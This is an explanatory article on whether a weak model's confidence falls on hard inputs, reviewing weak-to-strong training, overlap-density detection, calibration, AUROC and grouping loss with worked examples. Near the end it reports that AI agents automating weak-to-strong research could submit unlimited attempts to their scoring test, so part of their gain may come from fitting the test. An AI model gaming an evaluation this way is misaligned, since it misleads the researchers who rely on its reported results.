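# Does a Weak Model's Confidence Fall on Hard Inputs, and How Can This Be Tested?

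## What does it mean for a model's confidence to track difficulty?

A machine-learning model that classifies images or answers questions usually also provides a number, called its confidence, that indicates how certain its answer is. Sometimes getting this number takes extra work. When engineers have no answer key, they accept answers with high confidence and treat low confidence as a sign that the input was too hard for the model. Several methods for training and running language models depend on this interpretation, but it is ambiguous because "too hard" can mean different things.

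*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) had a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answer multiple-choice questions, most of them school science. It got 52.6% right on average. Larger models were to be trained on these answers as if they were correct, so the researchers needed a way to choose which ones to trust. One rule was to keep the answers to which the small model gave the highest probability. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4% before this training, 85.7% after training on the answers the rule picked, and 86.0% after training on a random selection. With correct labels it reached 87.0%. Showing the small model five worked examples before reading off its probabilities helped a little, and the larger model then reached 86.5%. The small model's confidence, whatever it was tracking, was not much use for picking labels.

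### What makes a model weak

A model is weak relative to another model, and researchers define weakness in different ways. Uzunoğlu and colleagues define it by size. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI work behind much of this research, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small pretrained models, which means they trained them further on correct labels for the task. Their weak models had therefore been trained on the task but had less general pretraining than the strong ones. The models in the study spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) define a weak model as one that cannot use certain parts of an input. In their theory, every input has an easy part and a hard part, and deleting the hard part does not change the weak model's output.

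A model's size is easy to measure but can be a misleading guide to its strength. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compared small and large commercial models at judging whether high-school students had understood a maths problem. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the expert raters on 91.7% of decisions, and OpenAI's large GPT-5.4 matched them on 91.0%. For studying confidence, it is more useful to define strength by the patterns a model can learn. Of two models for the same task, the strong one can learn patterns that the weak one cannot.

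School exams provide an example of such a pattern. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions and ran two crude solvers on them. One searches web text for a sentence that connects the question to an answer option. The other counts how often words from the question and the option occur close together. Both correctly answer that a barometer measures air pressure, because "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together. Both fail when asked which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" often appears in web text near the wrong options "hardness" and "mass".

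The link between "barometer" and "pressure" is an easy cue, a feature the weak solver can use to predict the answer. The mineral question needs a hard feature, one that predicts the answer but that the solver cannot represent. Here the hard feature is roughly that you can see a mineral's shine at a glance but not its weight. A hard-only input has hard features but no useful easy cue, and an overlap input has both. The word-counting solver has a cue for the mineral question, but the cue is misleading, and nothing so far guarantees that the solver would give "hardness" a low score.

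### Five ways to read confidence off a model

| Signal | How researchers compute it |
|---|---|
| Largest class probability | Take the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and keep the biggest. |
| Entropy | Add up −p log p over those probabilities. The sum is zero if one answer has all the probability and largest if all answers share it equally, so high entropy means low confidence. |
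| Agreement among repeated samples | Put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its output, and measure how far the answers coincide. |
| Agreement across rewordings | Put the question in several wordings with the same meaning and count the pairs of answers that match. |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. |

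Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, computed versions of all five. When a model wrote out a solution, they averaged its probabilities over every token (word or piece of a word) it generated, so the result mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about phrasing and layout. For repeated samples, they drew seven answers, grouped those that meant the same, and took the entropy over the groups, which is 0.68 for a four-to-three split and zero when all seven match. For rewordings, they used seven versions, including a reordering of the premises, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, which gave 21 pairs of answers to compare.

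The choice of confidence measure often depends on cost and access. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's interface does not expose token probabilities and that OpenAI's withholds them for reasoning models, while repeated sampling multiplies the cost. A model can state a percentage in the same response as its answer, but that percentage is also generated text, and how it relates to the model's other signals needs to be tested.

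### Three things that confidence might track

If one of these signals falls on some inputs, those inputs may be difficult in any of three senses. The model being tested may answer them wrongly. Most solvers may answer them wrongly, which Bao and colleagues call population difficulty and measure as the share of a reference group, in their case eight language models, that gives a wrong answer. Or the answer may depend on features the weak model cannot represent, regardless of how it or other solvers score. These senses coincide on many inputs and people tend to conflate them, but they differ often enough to spoil an experiment.

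A model can lack the features an input requires and still classify it correctly by luck. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this in *From Linear to Nonlinear* for artificial data modelled on photographs, where a dog's face would be an easy signal and its tail a hard one. Their weak model is a linear network, which only adds up weighted pieces of the image. On images that contain only hard signals, every such network is wrong exactly half the time. The proof pairs each image with a mirrored one of the same class, on which a linear network must give the opposite output. Since there are only two classes, one of the two answers is right. The model lacks the features it needs for all of these images, but a perfect detector of its errors would flag only half of them.

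A model can get a problem with high population difficulty right and one with low population difficulty wrong. Bao and colleagues give an example of each from competition maths problems they put to Qwen3-8B. The first is an equation in a complex number, which six of the eight reference models got wrong. Qwen3-8B got it right, but across seven rewordings it chose option A three times, chose the correct E twice, and gave no readable answer twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs of answers matched. The second starts from √(x+2) = 2 and asks for (x+2)². Qwen3-8B was the only one of the eight models to get it wrong, yet it answered all seven rewordings correctly. In both cases, agreement across rewordings followed population difficulty, but it was low when the model's original answer was right and high when it was wrong. A missing feature doesn't explain the error on the second problem, since the model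 could solve it in seven other wordings.

A wrong label can make every model appear to fail on an item that some models recognize. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the 1,892 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that all 66 image classifiers in a set got wrong. According to a later human relabelling, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. For 71% of the 1,892, at least one classifier had named something that the relabellers found in the picture. Only 11% were suitable for a collection of hard images, meaning that they showed a single object, had a correct label, and led no classifier to name anything in the picture.

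Wrong answer keys can also make easy exam questions look hard. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors. Many of the wrong keys in that subject belonged to fairly simple questions, such as picking out the description of a pandemic, and the reviewers suspected that someone had garbled a textbook's answers while extracting them. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 models. The questions flagged in the recheck averaged +1.86 on their difficulty scale and the others −0.10, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. If a small model confidently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key, it is marked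 wrong and looks overconfident.

Ambiguity is a milder version of this. In Burleigh's data, Claude Haiku's stated confidence averaged 91% where three human raters agreed and 83% where they split. Low confidence seems appropriate on the split decisions, but experts can disagree even when no feature is missing. Burleigh also warns that a simple factor such as conversation length could both lower the model's stated confidence and slow the raters down.

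Conversely, an item can be beyond a weak solver without being especially hard for others. Clark and colleagues put the 2,590 questions that both their crude solvers missed into a "Challenge" set and the rest into an "Easy" set. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge set and 41.2% of the Easy set, and the other grades are spread almost as evenly. Grade level is a rough stand-in for how many pupils would miss a question, because every grade's exam mixes easy and difficult items. The even spread therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that the questions the solvers missed aren't much harder for pupils. The word-counting solver's trouble with luster, for example, is weak evidence that a thirteen-year-old would struggle with it.

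### Calibration and the two AUROCs

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models to state their confidence as a percentage on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points overall.

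Correctness AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In Burleigh's test, Claude Haiku reached 0.857, GPT-5.4-nano 0.757 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.678. The Gemini model used only three different percentages in 2,100 decisions, nearly always close to 100, which left few differences in confidence for ranking its answers. Difficulty AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen easy input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen hard one. Computing it requires first deciding which inputs are hard, and in which of the senses above.

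A made-up example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions with two options each. Fifty contain an easy cue, and the model answers all of them correctly with confidence 1.0. The other fifty are hard-only, and it gets 25 of them right by luck, with confidence 0.5 on each. This model is perfectly calibrated and its difficulty AUROC is 1.0. Its correctness AUROC is only about 0.83, because a third of its right answers are lucky guesses with the same confidence as its wrong answers. If the model instead had confidence 0.75 on every question and gave the same answers, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but both AUROCs would drop to 0.5 because its confidence would be the same on easy and hard questions.

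### Where the answer matters

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weak one produced. Burns and colleagues introduced their version in 2023 as a stand-in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. They fine-tuned a large model on a small model's labels, and separately fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling the large model recovered when trained on the weak labels. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the large model reaches 70% on weak labels, it has recovered half the gap. They typically found a recovery of about half on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4.

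Later work has narrowed the gap by selecting which weak labels to train on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether each label is right. In the multiple-choice experiments, students trained on the labels it selected did as well as students trained on correct labels in five of eight model pairings, and better in one. Unlike plain confidence, the extra network must be trained on correct answers from another test.

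The other use is deferral, where a weak model handles every input first and passes some to a stronger model under a set rule based on its confidence. Burleigh simulated this with Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Passing on the 7% of decisions where Haiku's stated confidence was below 77% cut costs by 76% compared with using Opus for every decision, with no statistically detectable loss of agreement with the human raters.

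These uses need different things from confidence. Someone choosing labels wants to find the weak model's errors, so a lucky guess is as good as any other correct label. Deferring to a stronger model helps only where that model does better, so deferring inputs that are hard because their labels are wrong or their raters disagree mostly wastes money. Shin and colleagues need low confidence to show that the weak model lacks the features an input requires. Their method searches unlabelled data for overlap inputs, from which they argue a strong model can learn the hard patterns. It first sets aside inputs on which the weak model's largest class probability is low and treats them as hard-only. They reason that a weak model is less confident on such inputs because it has no access to the hard features.

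## Why would a weak model be unsure exactly where it lacks the needed features?

Shin and colleagues give the clearest argument that a model without access to hard features will be unsure on inputs that need them. They write an input's easy and hard features as two lists of numbers, x = [x_easy, x_hard]. If an input lacks one kind of feature, the matching list is all zeros, so there are four kinds of input.

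Suppose a weak model reading film reviews can spot words like "dreadful" and "superb" but can't follow anything subtler. "A dreadful film" is an easy-only input, "Its two hours felt like four" is hard-only, and "A dreadful film whose two hours felt like four" is an overlap input. "I saw it on a Tuesday" has neither kind of pattern, and Shin and colleagues leave such inputs out of their analysis for simplicity.

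They make three main assumptions:

- A1: every input splits into an easy part and a hard part.
- A2: the weak model has no access to the hard part, so f_weak([x_easy, x_hard]) = f_weak([x_easy, 0]).
- A3: the weak model's error rate on inputs with an easy cue, ε₁, is much lower than its error rate on inputs without one, ε₂.

None of these mentions confidence. A3 is about errors and is easy to satisfy in artificial data. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, 30% of the images contained only hard signals, and the trained weak network got 85.1% of test images right, almost exactly what it would score by guessing on the 30% and getting the rest right.

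Overlap inputs matter because of the gap between the two error rates. Suppose ε₁ is 5% and ε₂ is 50%. The weak model's labels for hard-only reviews are then no better than chance, so a strong model can learn nothing from them. Its labels for overlap reviews are 95% correct because it can use the word "dreadful", and those reviews also contain the subtler phrase. The strong model can learn from them that two hours feeling like four is a complaint, then apply this to reviews without a word like "dreadful". Only the overlap inputs can teach it the hard pattern, so their number limits how many useful examples it has, however large the dataset is. Shin and colleagues call the share of overlap inputs the overlap density.

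### The detection algorithm

Nobody labels overlap inputs in real data, and accuracy can't reveal them, since both models do well on easy-only and overlap inputs alike. Shin and colleagues' algorithm looks for the hard-only inputs first and then uses them as a reference:

1. Run the weak model on every unlabelled input and record its largest class probability. (The printed algorithm has "argmax", which would return the winning class instead of its probability. The later steps only make sense with the probability.)
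2. Sort these probabilities and find a threshold by change-point detection, a statistical method that looks for the place where a sequence shifts from one level to another.
3. Treat every input at or below the threshold as hard-only.
4. Compare each remaining input with every hard-only input by taking the inner product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Keep the largest absolute value as the input's overlap score.
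5. Find a second threshold in these scores by the same method. Inputs at or above it count as overlap inputs and the rest as easy-only.

For example, if the sorted probabilities are 0.52, 0.54, 0.57, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.98, the first threshold would fall after 0.57. A procedure that must always return one cut will do so even when the probabilities rise smoothly and don't form two groups.

For real data, Shin and colleagues changed the fourth step. They compared the network's last-layer activations instead of the raw inputs, because this gave clearer signals. After trying several alternatives, they also replaced the inner product with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations.

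A mistake in the first half of the algorithm spreads to the second, which uses the inputs flagged as hard-only as its references for hard features. Suppose each input has one easy number and one hard number. An easy-only input is (3, 0), an overlap input is (3, 2) and a hard-only input is (0, 2). Compared with the hard-only input, the easy-only input scores 0 and the overlap input scores 4, so the algorithm can separate them. Now suppose the weak model is also unsure about (2, 0), an easy-only input with a fainter cue, and the algorithm wrongly flags it as hard-only. Compared with this new reference, (3, 0) and (3, 2) both score 6. The algorithm keeps only the largest score for each input, which is now 6 for both, so it can no longer tell them apart.

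The weak model can also make the opposite mistake and be confident about a hard-only input, perhaps because of a misleading word. The input then becomes a candidate for overlap. Because it closely resembles the other hard-only inputs, it gets a high score and passes as an overlap input. The strong model then trains on the input's label, which may well be wrong.

### Why the confidence should be exactly 0.5

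Shin and colleagues derive their guarantee for a two-class logistic model. Such a model multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the products to get z, and turns z into a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its confidence is the larger of σ(z) and 1 − σ(z), so it can't fall below 0.5.

A hard-only input has the form [0, x_hard]. By A2, the weak model treats it as [0, 0]. Every weight then multiplies a zero, so z = 0 and the model outputs σ(0) = 0.5, whatever weights it has learned. An input with an easy cue would get exactly 0.5 only if its weighted features happened to cancel. Shin and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 0.5 detects hard-only inputs with perfect accuracy.

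This proof depends on three assumptions. First, the model must have no intercept, a constant that many logistic models add to z regardless of the input. An intercept of 2 would give every hard-only input a confidence of 0.88. Second, the easy features of a hard-only input must be exactly zero, not just uninformative. Third, the hard features must have no effect on the weak model's output, even one that doesn't improve its predictions.

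The second condition fails in the more detailed data model that Shin and colleagues use for their next theorem. In that model, the easy features of hard-only inputs average zero but vary randomly, so z is usually somewhat above or below zero and the confidence is somewhat above 0.5.

A 50% error rate over a group of inputs is compatible with high confidence on each of them, so knowing that the weak model is guessing doesn't show that it is unsure. Oh and colleagues' weak network is wrong on half of the hard-only images, but its output on a particular image needn't be zero, because it still responds to background noise and to pairs of hard signals that don't cancel.

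Even if all three conditions hold, a confidence of 0.5 shows only that the easy cue is missing, not that a hard feature is present. The weak model also receives "I saw it on a Tuesday" as [0, 0], so it gives that review 0.5 too. It therefore can't distinguish a review that a strong model could classify from one that nobody could. Shin and colleagues leave out inputs with neither pattern, so this problem doesn't arise in their analysis, but it could in any real dataset.

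Shin and colleagues later describe the method more cautiously. In their conference slides, the first step is to use high confidence to find inputs that are likely to contain easy patterns. Shin (2025) writes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, a blog post about the work, that inputs with low confidence are "likely to lack the patterns" the weak model can easily capture. Both versions seem easier to defend than a claim of perfect detection, and neither assumes that inputs without an easy pattern contain a hard one instead.

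### What Theorem 4.2 adds

Theorem 4.2, the paper's formal result on detection, concerns the second half of the algorithm. It assumes that the inputs of each class scatter around an average, with the same amount of random noise in every feature. Within one class, easy-only inputs scatter around [μ_easy, 0], hard-only inputs around [0, μ_hard] and overlap inputs around [μ_easy, μ_hard]. The theorem states that, on average, overlap inputs have a larger inner product with a hard-only input than easy-only inputs do, by ‖μ_hard‖², the squared length of μ_hard. This is because the averages for overlap and easy-only inputs differ by [0, μ_hard], whose inner product with the hard-only average is ‖μ_hard‖².

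Noise can still reverse the order in a particular comparison. If c is the variance of the noise and d the number of features, the theorem bounds the chance of this by

exp(−min(3‖μ_hard‖⁴ / (16dc² + 18c‖μ_hard‖²), ‖μ_hard‖² / 8c)).

The bound gets worse as noise or the number of features increases. Shin and colleagues' artificial data had 40 features, half of them hard, and a noise variance of 5. With those values, the bound drops below 5% only when ‖μ_hard‖² is above about 179, or an average of about 3 per hard feature, compared with a noise standard deviation of about 2.2. The true chance of an error may be much lower, since the bound is only an upper limit. But the theorem covers a comparison with a single hard-only input, while the algorithm takes the largest score over all hard-only inputs, which gives noise more chances to raise an easy-only input's score.

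The theorem makes it plausible that one can find overlap inputs by their resemblance to hard-only ones. But it assumes that the reference inputs really are hard-only, so the case for using confidence to find hard-only inputs still depends on the zero-input argument.

### What the experiments test

Shin and colleagues tested the method on language models using a setup from EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group that had repeated the OpenAI experiments with public models. The weak model was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the strong one was Llama 3 8B. For each of 19 datasets, they trained the weak model on one part of the training data and had it label the other part. They then ran the detection algorithm and built training sets of a fixed size, varying the share of detected overlap inputs from 0% to 100%. To save effort, they trained only a linear classifier on Llama's activations instead of retraining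 the whole model.

The strong model's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap inputs. It did worse than the weak model when there were too few overlap inputs or detection was too noisy. With more overlap inputs, it matched the weak model or did slightly better. In the best cases, it came close to a strong model trained on correct labels.

The number of inputs the algorithm flagged varied a great deal between datasets. These are shares of the data labelled by the weak model, averaged over 20 runs:

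| Dataset | Task | Hard-only | Easy-only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | Is a product review positive or negative? | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| SciQ | Is an answer to a science question right? | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| PAWS | Do two similarly worded sentences mean the same? | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| HellaSwag | Is this a sensible way to continue a text? | 59% | 10% | 31% |

These figures look reasonable, since product reviews are full of words that signal the label, while PAWS scrambles words so that shared vocabulary is a poor guide to meaning. But if the weak model had learned PAWS or HellaSwag badly, it would also have low confidence on much of that data, and the algorithm would still flag those inputs as hard-only.

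The accuracy results have a bigger problem as support for the confidence step. On HellaSwag, 86% of the non-overlap inputs were "hard-only", meaning that the weak model's confidence on them was low. Overlap inputs all had confident labels, so raising their share of the training set also replaced mostly low-confidence labels with confident ones. If the confident labels were more often right, the strong model could have improved even if the algorithm had picked at random among the confidently labeled inputs. Comparing overlap inputs with easy-only inputs of similar confidence would have separated the effect of overlap from that of label confidence.

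The researchers saw a similar trend on nine datasets from weak supervision, a field in which people write rough labelling rules and a program combines the rules' votes. The program, Snorkel, acted as the weak model and a small neural network as the strong one. When they used decision trees as the strong model instead, the results were noisier but showed the same trend. Inputs selected using a neural network were also useful for training decision trees. This suggests that the selection reflects a property of the data rather than a quirk of one model, though that property could be label quality.

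In another experiment, they used the algorithm to choose between two data sources, one with 90% overlap inputs and the other with 10%. This produced a better strong model than random sampling on some datasets, such as Amazon Polarity. However, they had created the two sources with the same detection algorithm, so a systematic detection error would have affected both the sources and the choice between them.

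To see which inputs the gains came from, Shin and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew every input's type. They set the hard features to zero for the weak model and trained the strong model only on the weak model's labels for overlap inputs. As they added overlap inputs, the strong model improved most on hard-only inputs, where the weak model was guessing. Adding easy-only inputs instead didn't help it there, and neither did adding hard-only inputs, because the weak model's labels for those were too unreliable. This is good evidence that strong models can learn hard patterns from overlap inputs. It doesn't test the detection algorithm, since the researchers assumed perfect detection and picked the overlap inputs themselves.

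In an appendix, the researchers tested the effect of imperfect detection by replacing a set share of the overlap inputs with other types. Hard-only inputs did the most harm, as expected given their random labels. A few easy-only inputs made little difference, but once they reached 30%, the strong model began to rely too much on the easy features. According to *The Overlap Paradigm*, a course project that reimplemented the algorithms, the graphs show that the strong model still beat the weak one when 30% or more of its training inputs were a mixture of both wrong types. The method can apparently tolerate a fair number of detection errors, but the researchers introduced these errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many the confidence step makes on its own.

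The closest the paper comes to answering this question is an artificial test with five data sources, four with overlap densities between 5% and 20% and one with 80%. The selection algorithm, which runs overlap detection in every round, selected the 80% source more and more often. To pass this test, a detector only needs to rank the 80% source above the others, which it could do while misclassifying many individual inputs. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices compare the inputs flagged as hard-only with inputs known to be hard-only.

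### Methods that replace the confidence step

Later researchers have mostly looked for better ways to select training labels without checking whether low confidence identifies hard-only inputs. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a separate classifier, P(IK) (for "I know"), to decide when to use weak labels. With GPT-2 as the weak model, this method recovered 65% of the performance gap on SciQ, compared with 61% for a standard method that encourages the strong model to be confident. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it recovered 15%, compared with −11% for the standard method. The network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on a weak model's activations serves a similar purpose to the P(IK) classifier.

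The strong model's representation of the data is another possible replacement, but results have been mixed. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on Llama's activations to predict the weak labels, then removed the roughly 10% of inputs on which the classifiers and the weak labels disagreed most. The strong model did worse than with ordinary training on all the labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a more successful attempt by AI agents. They had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. One of the resulting methods is called "Overlap Density" but works quite differently from Shin and colleagues' algorithm. It gives an input a high score if the strong model's activations predict its weak label, if similar inputs have the same weak label, and if there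 are many similar inputs. It also favours inputs on which the weak model is moderately uncertain, with a largest class probability of around 0.89. The agents explain in their notes that a weak model that is too confident may be using a shortcut, while one that is too uncertain is producing noise. The method keeps the top half of the inputs by total score.

This method discards inputs with very low confidence and does not treat low confidence as a sign of hard features. It recovered 75% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to the test that scored them, so some of that gain may come from fitting the test. The researchers also warn that such methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the dataset and models on which the agents found them.

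Another of the agents' methods recovered 68% of the gap using confidence alone, without trying to find hard features or overlap inputs. It trained the strong model first on the half of the data where the weak model was most confident, and then on all of it at a lower learning rate.

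## Can confidence respond to a feature the model cannot represent?

Shin and colleagues' zero-input guarantee covers inputs with no features that the weak model can represent, but most hard inputs have some. For example, the sarcastic review "A superb way to lose two hours" contains "superb", the word that makes sincere reviews easy to classify. A model that detects only that word can't distinguish the sarcastic review from a sincere one that contains it.

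Let r(x) be everything a model extracts from an input x, and let h be the procedure that turns r(x) into a confidence score. If x and x′ differ only in a feature the model doesn't represent, such as sarcasm, then r(x) = r(x′), so h(r(x)) = h(r(x′)). This holds for any h, including the largest class probability, the entropy and a stated percentage. With repeated samples, the two inputs can get different scores by chance, but the difference is only sampling noise because the model draws its answers from the same distribution for both. Agreement across rewordings is subject to the same limit, as long as the model also represents the rewordings of x and x′ identically. A rewriter who understood the sarcasm and spelled it out would break that condition, but the information would then come from the rewriter.

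In real language models, r(x) rarely equals r(x′) exactly, because any change in the text slightly changes the activations. The argument still applies if those activation changes don't help predict whether the model's answer is right. If they do help, the model represents something about the input's difficulty, even if it can't use that information to find the answer.

A model must give the same confidence score to inputs it cannot distinguish, and the best score is its average accuracy on them. If the model is right on 80 of 100 such inputs, the usual training losses are lowest at a confidence of 0.8. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) state the general principle that calibration is relative to the information a score keeps. A calibrated score must equal the average accuracy over all the inputs that receive it. If the score uses all the information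 available to the model, those are the inputs the model cannot distinguish. But a calibrated score can also be much cruder, like the constant 0.75 in the earlier example with 100 questions.

### A thousand inputs, three cases

Suppose a weak model sorts 1,000 inputs into two classes. 700 are easy and contain a cue that predicts the class correctly 95% of the time. The other 300 are hard, and the model can't represent the features that determine their class. Assume the model is calibrated and makes the best possible use of the features it can represent.

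In case A, the hard inputs have no cue and are split evenly between the two classes. The model can distinguish them from the easy inputs because the cue is missing. It has no information for predicting their class, so its confidence is 0.50 on the hard inputs and 0.95 on the easy ones.

In case B, the hard inputs carry the same cue as the easy ones, but the cue is right for only half of the hard inputs, like "superb" in a mixture of sincere and sarcastic reviews. All 1,000 inputs now look alike to the model, apart from which class the cue points to. The model follows the cue every time and gets 665 easy and 150 hard inputs right, so its confidence is 0.815 on every input. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its difficulty AUROC is 0.5.

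Case C is like case A, except that 80% of the hard inputs belong to one class. The model learns to pick that class whenever the cue is missing. This makes it right on 80% of the hard inputs, and its confidence falls only to 0.80.

| Case | Confidence on easy inputs | Confidence on hard inputs | Right answers | Difficulty AUROC | Correctness AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no cue, balanced classes | 0.95 | 0.50 | 815 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
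| B: same cue, right half the time | 0.815 | 0.815 | 815 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: no cue, 80% in one class | 0.95 | 0.80 | 905 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

Cases A and B have the same error rates, 5% on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones. An assumption about error rates, such as Shin and colleagues' A3, therefore can't establish that confidence falls.

In Case C, a threshold fixed in advance can fail even though the ranking is perfect. A threshold of 0.75, for example, would flag none of the hard inputs. A reader could also mistake the model's 80% accuracy on those inputs for partial learning of the hard pattern, when the model has learned only which class is more common.

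Real data probably mixes these cases. If half of the hard inputs had no cue and the other half had a misleading cue, the model's confidence would be 0.50 on the first half and 0.87 on everything else, giving a difficulty AUROC of 0.75. Every low-confidence input would then be hard, but so would 150 of the 850 high-confidence inputs.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss puts a number on the failure in case B. Let S be the model's confidence and Y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let C be the average accuracy of all answers with confidence S, and Q the true chance that the answer to this particular input is right. The expected squared error of the confidence score then splits into three parts:

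E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first part is calibration loss, the second is grouping loss, and the third is noise that remains even if the score equals the true chance. In case B, S and C are both 0.815, so calibration loss is zero. Q is 0.95 for easy inputs and 0.50 for hard ones, so grouping loss is 0.7 × 0.135² + 0.3 × 0.315² = 0.0425. This equals 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.45², the product of the two shares and the squared gap in accuracy. The noise is 0.1083, so grouping loss makes up 28% of the total error of 0.1508. In case A, grouping loss is zero.

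These figures depend on how the true chance is defined. A chance of 0.50 is correct for someone who knows only that an input is hard. A strong model that can answer the hard inputs could also identify the 150 that the weak model gets right, so the chance for each hard input would be either 1 or 0. By that standard, grouping loss is 0.1175 in case B and 0.075 in case A. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that some of the noise considered irreducible at one level of information can be explained at a higher one. The smaller figure is the relevant one for difficulty, because the larger one also penalizes the weak model for failing to identify which of its guesses were lucky.

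Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match observed accuracy, doesn't make confidence respond to a feature the model cannot represent. It maps each score to a new one, so inputs that had the same score still do afterwards. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show that an adjustment that keeps the scores in order doesn't change how they rank right and wrong answers, apart from ties. The same holds for easy and hard inputs.

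With real data, nobody knows the true chance for each input. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a way to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss without it. If the inputs with a confidence of 0.7 are split into two equal regions, and accuracy is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.01. It may be higher, since the true chances can also vary within each region. In their experiments, a decision tree chose the regions using half of the data, and they measured accuracy on the other half so that random patterns in the first half wouldn't be mistaken for real differences. They also corrected for small regions and for binning slightly different scores together, both of which inflate the estimate.

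They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the grouping loss estimates never exceeded 0.003. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on, the ConvNeXt Tiny network had a grouping loss of at least 0.036, about twice its calibration loss. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss to zero but left the grouping loss estimate at 0.039. A language model that matched questions to topics had no measurable grouping loss on topics it had trained on, and a grouping loss of 0.015 on new ones.

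The near-zero results don't rule out case B. The decision tree used activations from the network's penultimate layer, so it could only find differences that the network represented. In case B, easy and hard inputs produce the same activations, so the method would estimate a grouping loss of zero when the true value is 0.0425. To find the difference, the tree would need information from elsewhere, such as a stronger model's activations.

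Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended the method to language models that write out answers. They asked for people's birth years, companies' founders and songs' composers, with about 10,000 questions of each kind. On the composer questions, the stated confidence percentages of Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a grouping loss of at least 0.096. (Some of their squared errors exceed 1, so they evidently add the errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles the figures relative to the formula above.) Recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.95 to almost nothing but only reduced the grouping loss to 0.091. The researchers then used a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups based on the model's own embeddings. Recalibrating each group separately reduced the grouping loss to 0.009. Agreement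 among repeated samples had a grouping loss of about 0.01 before any recalibration.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) used the estimator to predict when a model needs more than recalibration, testing six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets. An estimate based on grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much more fine-tuning and similar methods improved decisions than recalibration did. Standard measures of calibration error and overall squared error each explained at most a tenth. The actual gains tended to be larger than the estimates, as expected if the method captures only part of the grouping loss.

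### Does "epistemic" uncertainty avoid the problem?

Many researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data that no model can remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in the model or its training data and could be reduced with a better model or more data. A missing feature is one of these limits, so epistemic uncertainty might seem to be the right signal for it. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with a deep ensemble. They train several copies of a network from different random starting points and measure how much the copies' predictions disagree.

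But the invariance argument applies to every network in the ensemble. If none of them can represent the hard feature, each gives the same prediction for two inputs that differ only in that feature, so their disagreement is the same too. With enough training data, all the networks would converge to 0.815 in case B and to 0.50 on the hard inputs in case A. The networks agree in both cases, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is close to zero on inputs where the missing knowledge matters most. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) points out that an ensemble drawn from one class of models leaves out the error caused by that class's limits.

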